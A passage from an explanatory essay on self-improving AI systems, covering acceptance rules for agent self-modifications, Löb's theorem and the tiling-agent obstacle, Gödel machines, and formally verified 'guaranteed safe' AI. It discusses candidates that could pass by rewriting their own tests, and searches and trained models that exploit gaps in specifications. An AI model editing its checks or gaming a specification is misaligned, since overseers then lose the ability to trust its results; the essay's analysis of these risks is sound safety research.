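| Rule for accepting a change | Final gain in percentage points | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Largest drop during a run, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues, less strict version | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
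| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

Accepting any change that scored higher let in many bad ones, yet the final gain was only about a point lower than with TRUST, and in two of the six settings it was higher. TRUST's main advantage in runs this short was that performance hardly ever fell during them.

The formal guarantee is also much weaker than these results: with the settings in the experiment, on average at most 30% of the accepted changes make the agent worse by 10 percentage points or more. The system reuses the same 200 tasks to judge its changes, so later candidates may be adapted to those tasks and look better than they are. The guarantee depends on an assumed limit on this effect, and Gao and colleagues leave open how to determine the limit from data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) raises the more general question of whether a system that has modified itself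 still performs well on tasks it hasn't seen.

### The part that stays fixed

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't change the language model or the rules for choosing which agent to modify. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules fixed to save computing time, and expect that later versions could edit them too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that makes the modification procedure editable.

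Wu and colleagues have a stronger reason to keep part of their system fixed. A candidate can't change the program that runs the tests, the access to the test data or the record of the error budget. If it could rewrite the test, it might pass by making the test easier, and the 5% limit would no longer be guaranteed. Any change to the test needs a separate argument that the new version is valid, which the test itself can't supply. A Gödel machine has no such protected part. It may replace any of its code, including its proof searcher, if the current searcher can prove that the replacement is useful.

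## Whether a system can trust a successor that uses the same proofs

Finding any existing proof instantly would make the basic search practical, but a machine that rewrites itself would still face a difficulty. Suppose it could build a successor that, like itself, acts only on proofs. To approve the successor by a general argument, the machine would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no such proof exists if both use the same consistent formal system.

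### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem, given in this form in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026), is:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

Anyone who trusts T accepts "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only when it can also prove φ itself. For example, unless T proves Goldbach's conjecture, it can't prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". If φ is 0 = 1, the sentence amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

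We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Let T′ be T with "not φ" as an extra axiom.
2. T′ proves that φ is false, so it also proves that T doesn't prove φ.
3. If T′ contained a contradiction, T could derive a contradiction from "not φ", and so prove φ. T′ can follow this reasoning. Together with step 2, it gives a proof in T′ that T′ is consistent.
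4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove this about itself. So T′ is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

### How the obstacle arises

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a program called the suggester, which proposes another action together with a proof in T. The proof has to show that the proposed action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent takes the proposed action if a proof checker accepts the proof, and otherwise takes the default. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent never chooses an action with lower expected utility than the default, however unreliable the suggester is.

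Now suppose the agent can replace itself with a successor that has a better suggester but the same checker, and that the successor's default is known to be good enough. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is.
3. So the successor will never do worse than its default.

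The agent can prove step 1 by inspecting the successor's code. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for an action only if it can prove that the action is at least as good as the default. Suppose the successor will run a factory and can repair the boiler, burn the building down, or do nothing, which is the default. T would have to prove that burning the building down is at least as good as doing nothing. Since step 2 has to cover every action, T would have to prove that none of them is worse than the default. For any sensible default this is false, so a sound system can't prove it.

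Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013, in work announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called agents that approve the construction of very similar agents "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle arises even if the successor is an exact copy, or if the agent does nothing to itself, since the agent at the next step is also a successor.

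Adding step 2 to T as an axiom would not solve the problem. An axiom can be written to refer to the system that contains it, but by Löb's theorem the new system would prove everything.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the same mistake with an everyday example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting still meets the goal. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

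An agent based on standard set theory can't make this argument because it can't trust its next version's proofs, so it presses the button. This lack of trust therefore also prevents a bad decision, and any way around it has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Why the agent can't check each action in advance

If the agent could list everything its successor will do, it could prove that each action is safe without relying on the successor's proofs. This works for very simple successors, such as programs that count from 0 to 49 repeatedly, but a successor worth building is usually less predictable.

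MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this problem Vingean reflection and announces a paper on it. An agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor more abstractly. *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers had good reason to think it would try to win and search effectively, because they knew how it searched through possible games. In the theory of tiling agents, this means that a proof can refer to "every action the successor takes" but can't list the actions.

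This problem arises even if the successor is only faster, not smarter. Suppose a Gödel machine could switch to a proof searcher a thousand times faster than its own. The old searcher would have to run for a thousand hours to determine which proofs the new one would find in its first hour, which would use up the time the switch was meant to save. The successor's actions also depend on future inputs, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to check one by one. The more a rewrite speeds up the machine, the more the machine needs a general argument for approving it, but Löb's theorem blocks the obvious one.

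### Successors with weaker systems

A formal system can prove that a weaker system is sound. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each later system add the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfying. Logicians commonly prove set theory consistent by assuming an axiom about very large infinite sets, and if one accepts that axiom, all of these systems are consistent.

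Seven is an arbitrary number. An agent could start with the system numbered 10¹²⁰, which would allow about as many rewrites as Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe has performed, so the limit would never matter in practice. But if the agent's utility function doesn't depend on when someone presses the button, the agent could also postpone the press 10¹²⁰ times, since each version can trust the next. To prevent this, the utility function would have to penalize delay.

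Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that the next is right about statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ holds of ℓ", where a machine can test ψ for any particular ℓ. If the environment is computable, ψ could be "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". Each system is still weaker than the one before, but because the sequence is infinite, an agent can justify any number of rewrites.

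The approach only works if the agent expresses its goals in this form. "Someone will press the button eventually" doesn't fit, because no finite amount of time can show that it is false. Excluding such goals also avoids the procrastination paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward can fit if later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite. The agent has to prove that for any two times t and t′:

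reward from the new action up to t + the most it could earn after t ≥ reward from the default up to t′

If the rewards and their weights are computable fractions, each comparison is a finite calculation. The new action's total reward is at least as high as the default's exactly when all of these comparisons hold.

### Keeping the checker, or replacing it safely

Making the checker permanent removes the need for self-trust. The agent can then rewrite its suggester without proving anything about the new one, because every later action still has to pass the same check. Anyone who believes that T is sound can conclude that every action is acceptable. The statistical version of the Gödel machine protects its tests in much the same way.

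But then the agent can't replace the checker with a faster one. It also can't approve a plan whose success depends on its own later choices. Suppose it has to decide whether to cross a bridge now or inspect the bridge first and then decide. To prove that inspecting first is at least as good, it may need to prove that its later decision will be a good one, and it again runs into Löb's theorem.

A more flexible rule allows a new checker if T proves that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a statement, the old one would accept some proof of it too. This requires T to prove only that certain proofs exist, not that their conclusions are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out.

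Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis developed for his 2009 doctoral thesis, starts with a simple checker and moves through a series of more powerful ones. The later checkers can treat many small steps as one, which makes proofs shorter and faster to check. Before each switch, the current checker has to accept a proof that anything the new checker accepts can also be proved in the original system. This rule is enough for a theorem prover, but an agent that used it still couldn't prove that its successor's actions will be good, so someone would have to tell it that this kind of replacement is acceptable.

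A checker can also be verified inside another prover. Magnus Myreen and Davis later did this for Milawa, down to the machine code. In 2006 John Harrison studied HOL Light, a prover for higher-order logic. With an extra axiom about a large infinite set, he proved that HOL Light's logic is consistent. Without that axiom, he proved the consistency of a version of the logic that has no axiom of infinity. Both times he used a stronger system to verify a weaker one, as with T₇ and T₆. Such proofs are very useful against programming errors in a checker, but they don't show that the stronger system's axioms are true.

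Some formal systems can prove their own consistency, including ones Dan Willard has constructed since the 1990s. Willard's systems avoid Gödel's second theorem because they are too weak to prove that every pair of numbers has a product. They therefore can't prove that every number has a square, which makes them poorly suited even to proofs about integer square roots. An agent also needs more than consistency, since a consistent system can still prove false statements about programs.

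### Proofs of limited length

Real machines only have time for proofs up to some length k, which makes the problem easier in one respect. For any particular φ and k, T can prove "if φ has a proof of length at most k, then φ", because there are only finitely many texts of that length to check. If one of them proves φ, then φ is a theorem and the sentence follows. If none does, T can prove that too, and the sentence follows because its condition is false.

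This method takes as long as blind search. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that there are much shorter proofs, of length at most polynomial in k, that T contains no contradiction of length up to k. But he also showed that these proofs must get longer as k grows. An agent may therefore be able to vouch for a successor whose proofs have a fixed maximum length, but each higher maximum requires a longer proof.

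It would be much cheaper to have a single proof that covers all limits. Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem shows what this would imply. As stated in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), it concerns a statement φ[k] that mentions the number k. Suppose T proves that for every k above some threshold,

if φ[k] has a proof of length at most k, then φ[k]

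Then for all sufficiently large k, φ[k] has a proof of length at most k. So the agent can still get general trust with little computation only for statements it could have proved anyway.

Critch's theorem also has a use in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code. The program DupocBot looks for a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When two copies meet, whether each cooperates depends on whether it finds a proof about the other. This dependence is circular, but T can prove that if there is a proof of length at most k that they cooperate, they do. By Critch's theorem, there is such a proof once k is large enough, so they find it and cooperate.

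Trust works here because the proof makes its own conclusion true. A proof that burning down a factory is safe would not have this effect, because whether the action is safe doesn't depend on whether someone has proved it.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about certainty, so another approach is to let the agent assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own reasoning. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others described such a system. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the systems based on proofs.

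Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them as it computes. It aims to prevent any bettor with limited computing power from winning without limit against these probabilities while risking only a fixed amount. Such a system learns to trust its future self in the sense that, if it supposes it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement at least about 90%.

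This guarantee holds only in the long run, and nobody can say in advance when the system will reach that point. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that the early beliefs of such a system can be almost anything. That is a serious weakness for an agent that must decide now whether to make an irreversible change. The known general method for logical induction is also far too slow to use, so the original problem of speed remains.

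Demski and colleagues try to show directly that some agents have no reason to change themselves. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before seeing its present observation. The argument of their main theorem is roughly as follows. Suppose the agent considers a modification that forces it to take action *a* in some later situation:

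1. Forcing *a* is worth as much as leaving the code alone and then choosing *a*.
2. That can't be worth more than leaving the code alone and choosing the best action in that situation.
3. The agent expects its later self to choose the best action.
4. So forcing *a* gains nothing.

The agent doesn't have to know which action its later self will choose, so this is a case of Vingean reflection. But each step needs assumptions. Step 1 assumes that the world never rewards or punishes the agent merely for how it makes its decisions. Each modification also may change only one later choice and can't force further modifications. The paper acknowledges that the agent must also judge the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew the choice, and compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. It describes its results as sketches and expresses the hope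 that a theory like logical induction will eventually support more realistic ones.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the value of later choices. If the agent's judgement is off by at most ε, no modification looks better by more than ε. For the agent to become stable, though, the error has to shrink to zero across all available modifications at once as the agent learns. The argument does not guarantee this.

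### Does the Gödel machine meet the obstacle?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same formal system. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent that by default continues as a Gödel machine. When it considers a new version of itself that uses the same system, it can't prove that the system is consistent, so it can't rule out that the new version would accept a proof of something false.

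Using a weaker formal system for the new version doesn't remove the whole problem. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on with its current version, but it can't prove that its current formal system is consistent. If that system were inconsistent, the machine might carry on and later accept any rewrite at all, which could by luck be the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the rewrite it is considering is better.

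The argument doesn't apply to some rewrites. In Schmidhuber's lever example, suppose that no other action can earn more than pressing the lever and that the machine earns nothing while it searches. Then pressing the lever from now on beats any plan that starts later, whatever the machine might prove in the meantime. The axioms about the environment limit what the machine could gain by continuing to search, so it doesn't need to trust its own later proofs.

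Schmidhuber's other example, in which the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, is harder. The machine can prove that the new subroutine gives the same results in half the time. To prove that this raises its utility, it normally has to show that it benefits from finding proofs sooner, which depends on whether it can rely on the conclusions of those proofs. The machine may therefore be unable to find a proof that looks easy to us. We could let the machine install any searcher that provably finds the same proofs faster, as Milawa does with its checkers. But this would give the machine a second criterion for rewriting itself, and Schmidhuber's optimality theorem relies on utility being the only one.

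This means that the Gödel machine might fail to approve a better proof searcher even with unlimited time, although this is the kind of rewrite that was supposed to remove the hidden constants. The limitation doesn't make the machine unsafe or contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the machine will find a rewrite.

### How much the obstacle matters

Critics of this research argue that we don't need to solve the problem, because we can require a proof of safety with every modification. Some safe modifications will have no proof, but the system can choose ones that are easy to verify, as programmers do. The critics also point out that program verification works well in practice despite the undecidability results, and that people don't seem to run into Löb's theorem when they plan changes to themselves.

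Defenders reply that their problem starts with this requirement. When we say that it makes the system safe, we infer "this is safe" from "there is a proof that this is safe". A system building another system with the same requirement has to make the same inference, but can't. They also say that undecidability is irrelevant, since the system can easily prove that a loop ends or that a sorting program sorts. The difficulty arises with a successor that will go on to design further successors, because the system must then establish that the successor will reason correctly.

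In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein calls an agent that acts only on proofs a "toy model". She expects a real system to use probabilities for most purposes, but thinks it would need formal proofs about its own code because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each of a billion rewrites has less than a one in 100 billion chance of going wrong, there is at least a 99% chance that they all go well. Experiments can't give that much confidence about situations nobody can simulate yet.

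The interview also discusses a suggestion by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, to use martingales instead of logic. A martingale is a random quantity, like a gambler's money in a fair game, that on average neither rises nor falls. The betting test for self-modifying systems described earlier uses this idea. Steinhardt argued that using martingales can limit the total probability of failure over a very long time, even with some risk at every step. Fallenstein agreed that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but thought that most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

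If people keep the checker fixed and trust the axioms, requiring a proof with each modification is enough to keep bad modifications out. The obstacle then makes the system too cautious, so it may reject many good successors, including copies of itself. The danger comes mainly from careless attempts to remove the obstacle, such as adding the axiom that leads to procrastination. Recent verified compilers and kernels don't settle how serious the excess caution is, because they are fixed programs that don't design their own replacements.

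Recent work has mostly looked for weaker kinds of trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. The claim about full certification is too strong, because an agent can still certify a simple successor by analysing its behaviour directly.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that is easy to confuse with Löb's. Any program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update must accept some update that isn't an improvement or reject one that is. The proof constructs an update that runs this program on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. Allowing the program to make random errors with a probability of up to one third doesn't help. The paper acknowledges that, for a program that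 judges single updates, the result is close to Rice's theorem. A checker that demands proofs errs by rejecting some good updates. By Löb's theorem, these can include updates whose safety is obvious to us.

Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees hold again if the system evaluates each of finitely many proposals for a limited time, but only for the score within that time. They construct a series of updates in which every step raises this score and lowers the true score.

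*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a small example in which one successful improvement does not show whether more will follow. An agent that solves one of four tasks builds a successor that solves two. In one version of the example, the successor's next modification leads to an agent that solves three. In the other, no later modification changes anything. Both versions have the same initial agent, tests and first successor, so no measurement at the first step can distinguish them.

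## Whether speed or specification is the harder part

Löb's theorem limits only machines that build other machines like themselves. A machine that just writes programs for people has no successor to vouch for, and its obvious problem is running time. This suggests a simple argument:

1. We can state the problem exactly.
2. We know a search that is certain to find a provably correct program if one exists.
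3. So the only thing missing is speed.

The claim about the search is true. The dispute is about whether we can state the problem.

### The argument that only speed is missing

Łukasz Kaiser argued in 2007 that a practical program search would be a way to create AI. He found it difficult to define intelligence mathematically, so he considered the problem of finding programs with specified properties. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any procedure a person could follow step by step. If an intelligent task can be done by such a procedure, some program performs it, and a good enough search would find that program. The search could also look for improvements to itself.

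On this view nobody has to define intelligence, but somebody still has to specify each task.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply a similar argument to AI safety. They list four steps for producing software with a proof that it is correct: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code, and generating the proof. They call the last two "the two really hard steps" and want people to write the specification with help from AI.

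They describe verification as a search problem. They were optimistic because AI had already mastered other exponential searches, such as those in chess and Go, and could split long proofs into shorter ones. Language models' recent progress at writing proofs has largely supported this optimism about speed.

### The 2012 proposal and the replies

In *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* (2012), jacobt, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, described a self-improving program for problems whose answers are easy to check. Each problem comes with a scorer, a short program that gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1. An optimizer is a program that takes any such problem and returns an answer. Its score is its average mark on a set of training problems, minus penalties for its running time and length. The length penalty is meant to stop it from simply storing the answers.

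People write the first optimizer. The system then runs it to search for an optimizer with a higher score, and installs any that it finds. If the search finds none, the system tries again with twice as much time.

jacobt expected this system to become good at protein folding, mathematics and chip design. It could also write programs with proofs, given a specification in the language of the proof assistant Coq. This would be very useful, jacobt wrote, "once we have a specification for friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts in people's interests.

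One commenter objected that jacobt had assumed the hard part, that an optimizer that did well on the training problems would also do well on new ones. In reply, jacobt agreed that this needed more theory but said the current optimizer would eventually find any better one, if only by brute force. A later comment compared this to typing random characters until they form an AI, which would work in theory but not before the heat death of the universe.

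The first commenter also argued that anyone with an airtight specification of friendly AI would already have friendly AI and wouldn't need the optimizer. jacobt replied that a specification is only a verifier. For example, we can specify a proof that P differs from NP, because a proof checker could verify one, but nobody knows how to write one.

jacobt was right about what a specification is. The halting specification is perfectly exact, and no program meets it. But the objection still has some force, because writing the verifier might be most of the work. If nobody could write a specification of friendly AI, jacobt suggested, the system could learn from people's ratings of proposed designs, though it might then produce designs that were merely persuasive.

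Another commenter doubted that the system would stay safe, because its users could ask it for a model of the world and then for a plan to achieve a goal in that model, which would amount to building an agent. Safety would then depend on a careful project keeping a monopoly on the technology.

The post's sample problem is to choose numbers that add up to 0 from the list 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9. The scorer adds the numbers at the positions given in the answer but doesn't check that the positions are different, a gap that none of the replies mentions. It would therefore accept −3 three times together with 9. The intended problem has no solution for a list such as 2 and −3, but under this scorer any list with a positive number a and a negative number −b has one, because b copies of a and a copies of −b add up to 0. A program that uses this trick needs no search, so the penalties for length and time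 favour it.

The post also gives positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, counting from 0, as a correct answer. The numbers at those positions add up to −2, so the scorer would reject them, but nothing in the system checks the scorer itself.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

A proof doesn't protect us from a mistake in the specification. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output is larger than the next one. A program that always outputs the empty list meets this specification, and the proof takes only a line or two because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

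A real sorting program needs a loop or recursion, and its proof needs an induction. The basic search therefore first reaches the program that returns nothing, and stops there. If the shortest proof for a real sorting program is 100 bits longer, the search reaches the useless program about 2¹⁰⁰ times sooner than it would reach the real one.

We can try to repair the specification by adding requirements:

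| Requirements on the output | A program that meets them | Output for 3, 1, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Output the empty list | (nothing) |
| In order, with the same length as the input | Output a zero for each number | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, and every output number occurs in the input | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The same, and every input number occurs in the output | Sort the distinct numbers, then repeat the largest | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
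| In order, with each number as often as in the input | Any correct sorting program | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

The first three programs are simpler than a real sorting program, so a blind search would probably find them or something equally useless. The fourth is more complicated than a real sorting program, so the search might well return a correct program despite the gap in the specification.

Omitting a requirement from the specification generally makes the search end sooner. Any program that meets the full specification also meets the weaker one, so the shortest proof for the weaker specification is at most slightly longer than the shortest proof for the full one, and it may be much shorter.

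Hutter acknowledges that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. If the specification describes the wrong function, his algorithm computes that function almost as fast as possible. Specialists make such mistakes even with small problems. About half of CLEVER's reference specifications, for example, contain arguable errors.

### Does a faster search make gaps more costly?

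A faster search makes the sorting specification easier to correct. If the search takes a second to return a program that always outputs the empty list, the user soon sees what is wrong and adds a requirement. If each attempt took a month, the same five versions would take five months. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, expect AI to help with specifications in a similar way, by criticising drafts and finding cases on which two candidate specifications differ.

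This works when a person can recognise a bad result by looking at it, but less well when bad results are rare or look good and the machine picks the candidate with the highest score. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, an informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A stand-in for "harm" may match our judgement in ordinary situations and fail once a powerful system optimizes for it.

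Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 gets the top score by exploiting a gap in the specification. If the machine picks the best of 100 random candidates, it has about a 1% chance of picking one of these. With 1,000 candidates the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. The specification has the same gap in all three cases, but the slower searches usually miss it because they try fewer candidates.

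Guided search can be safer than blind search when a specification has gaps. A programmer given the faulty sorting specification would probably still write a real sorting program, because programmers know what sorting means, and a language model trained on their code would probably do the same. But if we train the model further by rewarding whatever the checker accepts, we also reward it for exploiting gaps in the specification.

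Faster search makes some gaps in a specification easier to repair and others more dangerous. The dangerous gaps are the ones people can't see in the result, and these are more likely when the program acts in the outside world.

### AI systems with proved safety properties

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI systems to run only code that comes with a proof of safety. Computer chips would block any other code, and machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers would check a proof before acting. The AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

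Tegmark and Omohundro consider some useful specifications easy to write, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That specification doesn't stop a thief with a stolen password, and a proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as described. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover the hardware too, including sensors that detect tampering and erase the secret keys.

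Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof can protect us from a sufficiently capable adversary. By Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), any statement that holds in every model of some axioms has a proof from them. They conclude that, since computers have finitely many states, there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof.

This is right for a closed machine that the axioms describe completely, because one could in principle check every state it can reach. A machine that interacts with people isn't closed. Even for a closed machine, the proof may be much too long to write down, since one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. But failing to find a proof doesn't mean that an attacker can find a weakness.

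Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly model the outside world in their framework for "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The verifier may give a bound on the probability of failure instead of a proof.

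Faster proof search directly improves only the verifier, and how much this helps depends on the task. Speed is a large part of the problem in translating a program from C into Rust, because the old program can largely serve as the specification and the world model consists mainly of assumptions about inputs and attackers.

For a DNA synthesis machine, specification can be the harder part. It is fairly easy to specify that the machine must never make any sequence on a fixed list of pathogens. But to specify that it must never make anything harmful, we would need a model of how molecules cause disease, and better proof search would not give us one.

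The same goes for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. We could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss both options and present neither as solved.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

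Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove anything strong about a real-world system.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one proposal for proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider this a substitute for work on AI safety.

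Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this criticism. Even a perfect theory of physics, they write, wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on the details of human cells. They give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself need an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible.
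- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

The first reply is correct, but the guarantee may become very weak. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability falls to about 35% after twelve days. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. The system may be much safer than this, but the proof doesn't establish that.

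The second reply is less convincing. To carry out a harmful plan, an AI only needs a model that is accurate along one path to its goal, whereas proving a system safe requires a model that people can trust and that covers every relevant way the system could cause harm. An AI could therefore be dangerous long before anyone has such a model.

Every approach relies on assumptions, and tests assume that future conditions will be similar to those in the test. But a test can reveal an effect that nobody thought of modelling, which a proof can't do. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor systems while they run and switch to a safe backup if the model's predictions fail.

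Human behaviour is particularly hard to model. One suggestion is to describe a set of things people might do and require a proof that covers all of them. This avoids predicting what people will do, but if the set is very broad, few useful actions will be provably safe.

### Where the programmes stand

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The original plan included a team dedicated to the machine-learning research this required.

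In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had dropped that part. Several frontier models in a row had exceeded expectations, and Dalrymple, who led the programme, had come to think it would probably select no team. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists this part as cancelled.

The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* asks which systems and behaviours we can model formally, and how people and AI can write and review such models together. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the core mission of building mathematical tools for assurance hasn't changed, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. In both fields, engineers designed the things they need to model. The programme stopped paying for abilities that AI companies were already developing, but kept its work on models and specifications.

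The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no formula. AI may now be reducing the scaling problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects that coding agents could make verification practical for many more parts of computer infrastructure, though verification can't remove all risks.

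Specification is still largely an open problem. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that extracted an algorithm for addition from a neural network and turned it into Python code, which his team then proved correct in Dafny. The proof was possible because we know exactly what addition is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket, but could not write one in the same way to recognise their own mother. It also says that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose errors we can measure, and presents this as a vision for future research.

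### What a solution for unlimited computation is worth

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have argued that if we couldn't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we don't yet understand it. Nate Soares, then the institute's director, illustrated this with chess in 2015. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly, by working through every possible continuation. Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, but after Shannon's paper people knew what they were trying to approximate.

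By this standard, we understand how to write programs for an exact specification, but not how to build an AI that reliably acts in people's interests. An infinitely fast computer could run the basic search instantly, but we wouldn't know which specification to give it for such an AI. Given the faulty sorting specification, the search would still find a program that returns the empty list.

Learning the specification from human behaviour wouldn't solve this either. Dalrymple and colleagues report that even infinite data from most sources wouldn't uniquely determine a person's preferences. Some limits on proof are also unrelated to speed. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes one that arises when individual cases contain more information than the formal system can capture.

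The opposing view is that assuming unlimited computation removes the difficulties that matter most. Shannon's perfect method works equally well for Go, but Go programs couldn't beat the best human players until 2016, after researchers had found ways to learn which moves and positions were promising, an idea that isn't part of the perfect method. Similarly, the basic search finds a sorting program without any insight into sorting, so it gives little help to someone designing a faster method.

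A safety proof for an ideal design may also not apply to the approximation that people build. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AI will keep to its goals, "except via designing a fictitious AGI that can't really be implemented".

Some problems exist only because computation is limited. With unlimited computing power, an agent could examine every proof up to any fixed length that a successor might find, instead of having to trust the successor. It also wouldn't have to decide when to stop thinking. The institute's researchers developed logical induction partly to study how a limited reasoner should judge statements it hasn't yet proved.

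An infeasible solution is therefore worth more when we lack a specification than when we lack only speed. People already knew what they wanted from sorting programs and compilers, and most of the progress there has come from better languages, provers and trained models. For an AI that acts among people, even a solution that needed unlimited computation would be a considerable advance, because it would have to include the specification we lack.
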